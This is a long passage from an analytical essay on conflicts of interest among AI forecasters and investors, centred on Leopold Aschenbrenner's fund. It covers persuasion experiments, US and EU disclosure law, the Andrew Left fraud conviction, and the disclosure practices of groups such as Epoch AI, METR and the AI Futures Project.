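Another study of the same election ranked the markets differently. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), they rated 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's as accurate, and PredictIt beat both despite its tight limits. Clinton and Huang counted successes across whatever questions each platform offered, so a platform with harder questions would look worse. Crane and Strumpf compared probabilities for the same races, which is fairer, though Kalshi supplied much of their data.

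Even if Crane and Strumpf are right, their heavy traders had little in common with Aschenbrenner. Four-fifths of the money from traders with more than 100 trades came from people who held positions on both sides of a contract. They could profit whoever won, so they had little reason to want one result. They also chose how much to trade, so people who are good at setting aside their politics may be the ones who keep trading.

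They also learned the result within weeks and could easily sell if they changed their minds, which the fund could not do with its Anthropic shares in July. An investor who can't sell gains less from learning bad news early. The fund's debt also gave Aschenbrenner more reason to worry about share prices over the next few days than about AI in 2028.

### How people come to believe their own case

Experiments on persuasion measure the danger more directly, because researchers can randomly assign people to a side. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students play either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge had awarded, and they earned money or marks if they were close.

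The plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560. The researchers asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, and among those pairs the gap shrank to $4,676. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect on it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

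An earlier experiment by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer tested when the bias arises. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the case settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but much weaker. These results suggest that a role affects how people take in new evidence. Aschenbrenner formed his main views before he had a fund, but he has read later reports on AI progress as an investor.

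In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, because students in an invented lawsuit may not take much care. The debaters were mostly experienced students who badly wanted to win. The organisers randomly assigned them to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then asked them how likely certain relevant statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy.

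Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group rated the facts that helped its own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. The debaters also became about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not clearly reduce either gap. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts, but no less biased in their confidence.

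Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. This seems to count against the idea that a large stake would keep Aschenbrenner from deceiving himself, but the debaters' bias cost them very little. It made them about 4 percentage points less likely to win the prize than the competition's judges, who had no side, a difference worth €2 when the prize is €50. Aschenbrenner can lose billions of dollars of his and his investors' money by misjudging prices, so he has far more reason to check his beliefs, at least on questions that markets settle soon.

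Aschenbrenner's mix of incentives is closer to that of an earlier laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, which they summarise in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020). The 688 participants took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, so they lost money by overrating themselves. Those who knew they could also earn money by persuading others of their ability became about 6 percentage points more confident. The extra confidence also made people more persuasive, so they could gain by fooling themselves.

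In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, cited by Schwardmann and colleagues, 99 participants advised others on investments, and some could earn a commission for recommending one particular asset. Those who could earn it were 17 percentage points more likely to choose that asset for themselves. Their own choice was sincere, but the commission had influenced it. Similarly, if Aschenbrenner has nearly all his money in the fund, as is claimed, that can be good evidence that he believes his forecasts, but it doesn't show that he reached them impartially.

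The bias could be weaker or stronger in Aschenbrenner's case than in these experiments. He chose his side because he already believed in it, whereas the organisers assigned the debaters their positions. Laboratory studies may also overstate the effect, since the bias among debaters was only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier experiments. But the debaters held their positions for an hour, while Aschenbrenner has defended his in public for more than two years, with investors, employees and his reputation depending on it.

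He could set out the best case against each major forecast, which is the remedy that worked for the business students. The November letter partly does this with its concession that a chip shortage limits how many experiments researchers can run.

### What a direct test would measure

None of these studies follows AI forecasters before and after they invest. In a good test, a group of forecasters would give probabilities on the same precise questions over several years, such as whether Anthropic's revenue will pass a certain figure by a certain date. Only some of them would acquire a stake partway through. The table shows invented Brier scores for such a test, with lower scores being better.

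| | Before the stake | After the stake | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who acquire a stake | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Peers without one | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The investors did worse than their peers by 0.03, although their own scores improved. The peers' scores improved by 0.04, perhaps because the later questions were easier, so the investors' improvement doesn't show that the stake did no harm.

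The test should also measure the direction of the errors. Suppose the investors give an average probability of 70% to events that would help their holdings, but only 60% of those events happen. Their forecasts then lean 10 points towards their own interest. If the stake also made them research more carefully, the two effects could cancel out in the Brier score, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss both. Both effects may be present in the share analysts, who made more effort and set higher target prices.

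Choosing a fair comparison group would be difficult, because people who invest in AI probably already expected faster progress. Rules that force people to sell would help. Chan and colleagues think that investment banks' bans on share ownership may explain why fewer analysts owned shares by the end of their study. Analysts who sold because of a ban did not choose when to sell, so a later change in their forecasts would be better evidence of how owning shares had affected them.

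The test would also need many questions. If the gap between an investor's score and the peers' score typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next, the test would need about 700 questions before the investment and 700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap changed by 0.03. No single forecaster is likely to answer that many, so researchers would have to combine results from many people.

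Few of the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essays came with probabilities, which makes them hard to score. His November letter is easier to score because it makes dated claims, such as its revenue forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2027. If he and forecasters with no money at stake recorded probabilities for those claims now, readers could compare their accuracy in about a year. Readers still wouldn't know how well he would have forecast without the fund.

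## What the law requires of people who publish forecasts and trade

In the United States, what people must disclose about their investments depends mainly on their role. An investment adviser must tell clients about conflicts of interest, and a stock analyst at a bank must disclose them in each report. Someone who publishes opinions for the general public usually doesn't have to disclose anything, though fraud law applies to everyone. Aschenbrenner advises his fund and also publishes essays for the public, so he has much greater legal duties to his investors than to his readers.

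### What an adviser owes clients

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others, for pay, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The leading case on advisers' duties is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc., et al* (1963). Capital Gains mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 it engaged in what traders call scalping: it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold at a profit once the recommendation had pushed up the price.

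The SEC had not proved that the recommendations were bad or that any subscriber had lost money, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it didn't need to. The Court held that scalping without telling clients "operates as a fraud or deceit" on them. The remedy was disclosure, so the firm could keep buying before it recommended as long as subscribers knew. The Court also reasoned that a stake can sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", which fits the experiments on self-persuasion, so even an honest adviser has to disclose it. Under SEC guidance since 2019, advisers must either remove a conflict or explain it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

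A federal appeals court held in *Goldstein v. SEC* in 2006 that a hedge fund manager's client is the fund, not the people who invest in it. The next year the SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-8, which bars advisers from misleading a fund's current or prospective investors. The rule covers false statements and true ones that mislead because they leave out an important fact. A careless manager can violate it without intending to deceive anyone.

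### The exemption for publishers

The Advisers Act does not cover the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication of general and regular circulation. The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's firm after he was convicted of several offences, including misusing a client's money, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption covered the newsletters, so the SEC could not use the Act to stop them. Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice tailored to a client's needs, without licensing the press.

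The exemption has limits. The Court expected a genuine publication to offer disinterested commentary, and it noted that nobody had accused Lowe of promoting shares he owned. In 2000 the SEC sued Yun Soo Oh Park, an internet stock picker, under the Act. It accused him of taking secret payments to promote a company and lying about his own trades. Park argued that his advice was exempt because it was impersonal, but the judge let the case go ahead.

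The exemption also does not cover what an adviser sends to his own clients. The Court wrote, in a passage quoted in the Maine Legislature's notes on securities law, that Congress did not mean to exempt publications that advisers distribute as a normal part of "servicing their clients". The exemption seems to cover Aschenbrenner's essays, which are free to anyone, but not his letters to the fund's investors.

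### Analysts at banks and brokers

Analysts who write about shares for brokerage firms must follow two sets of rules. The SEC's Regulation AC, adopted in 2003, requires each research report to include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects his personal views, and to state whether any of his pay was tied to those views. Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires the report to disclose whether the analyst or anyone in his household has a financial interest in the company, whether the firm owns 1% or more of the company's shares, and any other important conflict the analyst knows of. Firms must also stop analysts from trading against their own latest recommendations.

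These rules require an analyst to disclose that he owns shares he writes about, even if he certifies that he believes everything in his report. By that standard, the evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts would not excuse him from listing his holdings.

FINRA's rules on research reports don't bind Aschenbrenner, because he works for a fund, not a broker. Even if they did, they probably wouldn't cover his essays. FINRA defines a research report as a written analysis of shares, companies or industries that gives a reader enough information to base an investment decision on, and it excludes commentary on economic, political or market conditions.

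### The European rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on the speaker's job. Under Article 20, people who publish investment recommendations must present them objectively and disclose their interests in the shares concerned. For professionals such as banks and independent analysts, this rule covers even indirect suggestions, including an opinion on what a share is worth. It covers anyone else only when they directly propose an investment decision, such as when a blogger or an engineer tells the public to buy a particular share. People outside finance who repeatedly make such proposals and present themselves as experts have more detailed duties.

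The regulation also bans, as market manipulation, taking a position in a share, giving an opinion on it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. These rules cover shares that trade on European venues, even if the speaker is elsewhere, and many large American companies' shares also trade in Germany.

The table shows how the rules would treat three public statements by someone who owns the shares in question.

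| Statement | Broker's analyst, US | Independent publisher, US | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The largest AI cluster will need 10 gigawatts by 2028" | No duty to disclose | No duty | No duty |
| "Shares in this power company are worth twice their price" | Must disclose | No general duty, but must not mislead | Professionals must disclose |
| "Buy shares in this power company" | Must disclose | No general duty, but must not mislead | Anyone must disclose |

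Most of the essays consist of statements like the first. A forecast of electricity demand can raise the price of a power company's shares, but no rule in the table treats the forecast as advice about those shares.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

The words "must not mislead" matter more now because of the case against Andrew Left, a short seller who published reports as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On 1 June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. The jury acquitted him on four other counts, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026).

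According to prosecutors, Left took a position in a company and prepared to close it before he published anything. He then announced a target price far from the market price and closed the position as soon as the market reacted. Suppose he sold a share short at $100, told followers it was worth $50, and had an order waiting to buy it back at $92. Followers would assume he was holding on for $50, but he would be out at $92 and would gain nothing more if the price went on to fall to $50. They said he also used cheap options that expired within five days of publication, which would have been useless to someone waiting months for the target.

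The Justice Department called Andrew Left's statements false and misleading. But according to Fenwick, the case did not depend on his reports being untrue, and some of the companies he attacked later faced action from regulators over fraud. Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* reports that Left told the jury, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true." A trader can therefore believe his opinion of a company and still commit fraud by misleading people about his trades.

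The legal theory concerns half-truths. People generally have no duty to announce their trading plans, but if they talk about their positions, they must not leave a false impression. Prosecutors relied on *SEC v. Gallagher*, a 2023 ruling that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a "duty to tell the whole truth", including any present plan to trade the other way. The indictment alleged that Left's recommendations often implied that he would profit only if his advice was right, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*. Beyond the quick trades, it also alleged that he posed as independent while hiding payments from a hedge fund.

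Left's disclaimer warned that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he *would* trade and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Other short sellers have since made their disclaimers more explicit. Muddy Waters, for example, used to state that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and has since added "possibly all".

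Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, thinks the judge gave the jury the wrong test. He argues that she took the idea of a half-truth from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about what companies tell investors when they register shares for sale. Left, he says, was not selling shares in his own company and owed his followers no special duty. The objection is serious because the ruling could make an ordinary change of mind look suspicious. A trader who says he is short and buys the shares back two hours later may have planned to do so, or the price may have fallen further than he expected. Prosecutors had Left's waiting orders and short-dated options as evidence of a plan, but other cases may be less clear.

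The court set sentencing for 31 August, and Left faces up to 25 years in prison. He told Semafor that the case was important to free speech (*Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*). The trial court had already rejected his argument that the First Amendment protects a commentator from having to reveal his trading plans, but an appeals court could still narrow the rule.

### Confidential information

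Section 204A of the Advisers Act requires every registered adviser to write and enforce policies, suited to its business, against the misuse of material nonpublic information (facts unknown to the market that would matter to an investor). The SEC can punish an adviser for weak policies even if nobody traded illegally. In 2020 the investment firm Ares Management paid $1 million to settle such a case. One of its employees sat on the board of a company whose shares Ares was buying, and the SEC found that Ares had not properly checked whether he had passed on inside information.

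Suitable policies for Aschenbrenner's fund would have to cover his marriage to Balwit, because she works at Anthropic. SEC Rule 10b5-2 presumes that people owe a duty of confidence to a spouse who tells them inside information. Anyone who trades on that information breaks the duty unless they can show that the spouse did not expect them to keep it secret. The rule also covers other people who habitually share confidences, so it could have applied before the wedding.

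The duty may extend beyond Anthropic's own shares. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading in another company's securities. After learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he had bought options on a similar drug maker whose shares were likely to rise on the news. Panuwat appealed. If courts accept this reasoning, someone who learned in confidence that Anthropic was about to sign a large computing contract could break the law by buying shares in the supplier.

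Aschenbrenner wrote in the introduction to his essays that they drew on public information, his own ideas, general field knowledge or "SF-gossip". An investment adviser who hears such gossip, unlike an essayist with nothing to trade, has to ask where it came from and whether the speaker was free to pass it on. Anthropic's listing in November makes these questions more pressing, because the fund can now sell its Anthropic shares to members of the public who know much less about the company. No public evidence shows that the fund has traded on inside information, but its policies are not public, apart from the summary that registered advisers must file with the SEC.

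### What Aschenbrenner disclosed

Aschenbrenner told the public about the firm on the day he published the essays, but has mostly kept its investments to himself and his investors, except where the law required him to report them.

| Date | What he or the fund disclosed | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | That he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI, and the order in which he expected AI investments to pay off | The public, through his interview with Patel and the essays' website |
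| From September 2024 | How much money the fund had raised, but not what it owned | The public, on Form D |
| From early 2025 | US-listed shares and bought options, up to 45 days after each quarter ended | The public, on Form 13F |
| From August 2025 | Individual stakes above 5%, such as Core Scientific | The public, within days of the purchase |
| 24 and 30 July 2026 | The fund's losses, and later its sale of shares and removal of leverage | Investors, until newspapers obtained the letters |
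| 24 November 2026 | Detailed forecasts, the causes of the July loss and the main holdings | Investors, until a copy appeared online |

The 2024 disclosure was good for its time. Anyone who heard the interview knew that Aschenbrenner meant to profit from AI, and he said he expected Nvidia and TSMC to gain. He could not have listed the fund's holdings, because the fund does not seem to have had any until that autumn. The website's notice is weaker because it is on an undated "About" page, separate from the essays' recommendations on power plants and computing clusters.

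That general notice became less informative as the fund grew. A reader in 2024 would have guessed that the author gained whenever AI companies did. By March 2026, the fund held large puts on chipmakers, so that guess could be wrong for some companies, and a reader could have only partly corrected it from the filings.

None of this appears to break the law. The essays give opinions about technology and policy, and US law does not require their author to list his investments in them or to update the essays when he buys shares. Informal talks with officials do not oblige him to report his finances either, though a seat on a formal government advisory committee could have.

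As far as the record shows, he also has not followed Left's pattern of recommending a named share to the public and then quickly selling it. During the DeepSeek sell-off, his buying matched the reassuring view that others attributed to him. The 2026 puts are a harder case, because many people assumed from his optimism that he was betting that chip shares would rise. But a forecast about AI does not imply a position in Nvidia, and he had no general duty to correct their assumption. He would have faced more legal risk if he had told an interviewer in April that he was betting on Nvidia without mentioning a larger bet against it.

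The fund's sale of Core Scientific shares the day after it disclosed its stake was probably less serious than it looks. Investors with more than 5% of a company must report a material change in their holding within two business days, and a change of 1% or more of the company's shares counts as material. The fund sold 1.6 million shares, about half of 1%. A smaller sale can still be material if it contradicts something the investor has just told the market, but the fund was buying again within weeks.

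### His letters to investors

The letter of 24 July 2026, which invited investors to add cash days before the sale to Citadel, carries more legal risk than anything in the essays. If the fund was already struggling to meet margin calls when Aschenbrenner wrote it, leaving that out could have broken the rule against misleading investors. If the calls came afterwards, the letter was only a bad forecast. The SEC has asked for the banks' records, which would show when the calls came.

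The November letter raises smaller issues. In it, Aschenbrenner overstated Nvidia's revenue guarantee to SharonAI, which breaks the rule only if the overstatement matters to investors and he was at least careless. It is less likely to have caused harm because the fund was not taking new money.

He also told investors that Anthropic was the fund's largest holding and that he might reduce it. Disclosing this is much better than praising the company without mentioning the stake. After the Left verdict, though, saying "might" protects a speaker only while he is undecided. If Aschenbrenner had already planned to sell, "might" would be as weak a defense as the "may" in Left's disclaimer, especially if he expected the letter to become public.

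Andrew Left called it inconceivable that he could have moved the shares of very large companies, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*. Aschenbrenner could hardly say this about the smaller companies he invests in, since HIVE rose 34% in a morning on talk about one of his filings. The more his words move prices, the more easily a regulator could argue that his trading plans matter to his audience.

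### Whether disclosure makes advice better

Most of these rules assume that people who know about a conflict can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess how much money was in several jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for more accurate guesses. Other students served as advisers, who could examine the jars up close and suggest a value.

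The researchers paid some advisers more when the guesser's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. Half of the advisers paid for high estimates worked with guessers who knew about this incentive.

| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

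Disclosure made the advice more biased. Conflicted advisers gave estimates that were $4.00 higher on average when guessers knew about the conflict. Those guessers went $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but the extra $2.67 did not offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who were not told about the conflict, while the advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to do so once they have given fair warning.

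Later experiments show that the effects of disclosure depend largely on how it happens. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he admitted a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow his advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

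Readers of the essays are in a better position than the guessers. They read in private, owe Aschenbrenner nothing, and get much of what they know about his holdings from filings and reporters. They can also check some of his figures against other sources, which the guessers could not do with a jar across the room. His investors face more of the social pressure than readers do, because some are his friends and he writes to them directly.

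The coin-jar result is still a reason to expect little from a standard disclosure that the author runs an AI fund. Readers can't tell from it how far to discount "full-on superintelligence in 2028", and it could leave the author feeling freer to exaggerate. A list of his positions, with their size and direction, would at least show which of his claims would make him money if people believed them. Neither the Advisers Act nor fraud law requires him to publish one.

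## What other AI forecasters disclose

Most prominent AI forecasters have a financial stake in AI, and few have published rules about what they may own. Research organisations usually name their funders but reveal little about their employees' investments. Some independent writers and traders state their positions alongside their arguments, while others disclose them only in filings and interviews.

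### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath funding

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data on computing power, data centres and the abilities of AI models. It also invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI's *Support us* explains that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning when he joked that his fund was a hedge. Epoch's profits go to a nonprofit rather than a fund manager, but it still benefits financially if the growth it measures continues.

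Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an older version of the same page, covered the stock holdings under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current version covers them in the answer to a question about whether Epoch invests in AI. Neither version lists the shares or their value, or mentions whether employees may trade before Epoch publishes a finding, though Epoch may have an internal rule on this.

Epoch is much more open about donations. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given it about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 towards a new benchmark, and Shulman, his research director, gave $100,000 in 2023. Epoch also works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the hedge fund Bridgewater. It doesn't publish what these clients pay, so readers can't tell how much of its income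 comes from companies whose models it tests.

Epoch now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship of its research, after being slow to do so for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research* (2025) reported that Epoch was facing public criticism by January 2025.

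Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. In *What is Epoch*, Epoch AI calls its handling of the disclosure a mistake and accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch has committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them.

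No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI had used a different version and probably more computing power. By publishing a result that was awkward for its own client, Epoch gave better evidence of its independence than a policy could.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

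That same month, Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Mechanize aims to automate all work, and in its announcement it estimated the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the total wages paid worldwide. Critics complained that donors worried about AI had paid for research that was now helping a company speed up AI development.

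The founders' forecasts helped their business less than this suggests. Besiroglu and Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast that month in an episode titled "AGI is still 30 years away", which is much later than Aschenbrenner predicts. But Mechanize can make money without AGI by 2027, because it can sell to AI companies while automation is still partial. Its founders have a stronger financial reason to argue that automation is valuable and desirable than to argue that it is close.

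Readers can easily learn from their current work that they run the company, but not from their older Epoch papers, which came out before they had the stake.

### The AI Futures Project and Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor it does not name. Its website has no statement on authors' investments, so it is unclear whether the project has a rule about them.

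Kokotajlo has a well-known stake in OpenAI. When he left the company in 2024, he risked losing about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. By May 2024 he had confirmed that he still had the equity. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, so if he kept all of it, his stake could have grown to almost $12 million, before allowing for dilution from new shares. His biography on the project's site mentions his work at OpenAI but not the equity.

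His willingness to lose that money is stronger evidence of sincerity than Aschenbrenner's fund, because he had nothing to gain financially by refusing. He still has a conflict of interest, since a forecast of rapid progress could make OpenAI shares more attractive, though the stricter oversight he supports could make them worth less. In June 2024, when he probably still had a stake in OpenAI, he signed a letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

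### METR's rules and Anthropic's veto

METR, the evaluator whose estimate Aschenbrenner relied on in his November letter, has one of the strictest funding rules in the field. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in its report on the company concerned.

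METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner, but the company allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her give the shares away. In September 2021 she signed a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Under the pledge she would keep $20,000 of a $100,000 gain, which greatly reduced her incentive to favour OpenAI but did not remove it.

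A company can also influence an evaluator without paying it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses in an appendix that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic let the review appear without redactions, although METR judged the company's evidence inadequate while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was very low. Readers of a published review still can't know whether the company blocked harsher ones. In this case, Anthropic had also let METR tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if it never appeared. In future, METR wants companies to have the right to redact reviews but not to block them.

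METR also discourages a kind of betting that Hanson and Caplan would normally praise. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that they could easily slip up by forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. If someone testing an unreleased model suddenly bet on a breakthrough, other traders could guess the result.

AI research groups differ on which conflicts of interest they allow. Apollo Research accepts market-rate fees from the companies it evaluates, but not fees that depend on the result. It bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. FAR.AI, a safety research group, limits funding from AI developers to 10% of its revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Policy researchers at GovAI must withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong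 conflict. GovAI also disclosed that the chair of its advisory board, Allan Dafoe, worked at DeepMind.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a monthly survey of 339 experts, including technical staff at leading AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) names Open Philanthropy and the donor Craig Falls as funders on its first page. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* reports that it gave $1.07 million for the panel. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists a further $10.08 million over three years for the institute's wider work. FRI has no readily available public policy on the investments of its staff or panellists, though it may have a private one.

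The panel offers some indirect evidence on whether a financial stake affects forecasts. People in industry, who are the most likely to own shares in AI companies, gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This counts against a large bias among ordinary employees, but the industry group probably included people without equity, and some of the academics may have owned AI stocks.

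Company leaders, who have the largest stakes, were far more optimistic than the survey's panellists. Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average panellist gave the "rapid" scenario only a 23% chance. The leaders' financial interest could explain the gap, but so could their knowledge of unreleased models.

Forecasters who were more independent weren't necessarily more accurate. In 2025 the median panellist expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. On this one question, progress was closer to the fast pace predicted by company leaders, who had the most to gain from it.

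### Donors, spouses and pay in shares

A researcher who owns no AI shares may still depend on funding from someone who does. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, Moskovitz and his wife finance Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. All three organisations fund Epoch, two fund METR, and one funds the AI Futures Project.

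The grantees' funding pages list these organisations but not their donors' investments, so readers have to make the connection themselves. Receiving a grant is a weaker conflict of interest than owning shares, because a grant already paid doesn't grow when Anthropic's value rises. But the donors may then have more to give, and researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise a company their donor partly owns. However, many of the researchers these donors support warn about the dangers of AI, and such warnings don't obviously raise Anthropic's value.

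Nonprofits could soon hold such shares themselves. In November 2025 OpenAI began letting eligible current and former employees donate equity to charity (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*). A safety organisation that accepted OpenAI shares and kept them would have a direct financial interest in the company. METR bans gifts from employees of leading AI companies, which prevents most such donations to METR.

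Laboratory staff often receive a large part of their pay in shares, which they may be unable to sell even after they leave. Fortune (2026) interviewed one former OpenAI researcher in this position, Ho, in July about the finances of AI companies. Ho argued that the laboratories capture only a fraction of the value their models create, and admitted to thinking about his own locked-up OpenAI equity. The interviewer included both comments, so readers could judge his argument with his stake in mind. Employees who post forecasts online usually have no interviewer to mention their stake.

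Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that even METR has to compete with the laboratories for researchers, because it needs staff who understand the newest safety research and might otherwise work at a laboratory.

Holden Karnofsky has a closer tie to Anthropic than Aschenbrenner does. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and wrote an influential series of essays in 2021 arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed in its public explanation of the grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. In later articles, Karnofsky disclosed the marriage and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He joined Anthropic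 in 2025.

These notes put the relevant facts next to the argument or decision they might affect. They didn't include the value of the shares, which would have helped, since a small holding and a fortune create very different incentives. Open Philanthropy's published summary of its conflict-of-interest policy has a section on personal investments, a subject that Epoch's and the AI Futures Project's pages leave out.

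### Forecasters who trade or invest

In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario in which AI agents replace so many office workers that the economy falls into a financial crisis. In the scenario, companies cut staff and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to further layoffs (Fortune, 2026). Shares in several companies named in the essay fell sharply. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that Ken Griffin founded, published a rebuttal arguing that Citrini misunderstood economics and how quickly businesses adopt technology.

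James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, said the firm's model portfolio was not positioned for a financial crisis, though a reader might have assumed the authors were betting on a crash. The portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other AI stocks, according to Oninvest, and Citrini had not sold short ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, all of which the essay named. The essay was free, but only paying subscribers could see the portfolio, so most readers learned this from interviews after prices had fallen.

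His co-author, Alap Shah, runs Littlebird, which sells an AI assistant. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* suggests he could be accused of talking his book, since Littlebird would benefit if AI agents took over office work. The essay might still have hurt him if it had led governments to restrict such agents. Both authors' businesses depend partly on people taking rapid AI progress seriously, though the essay's gloomy tone makes it look disinterested.

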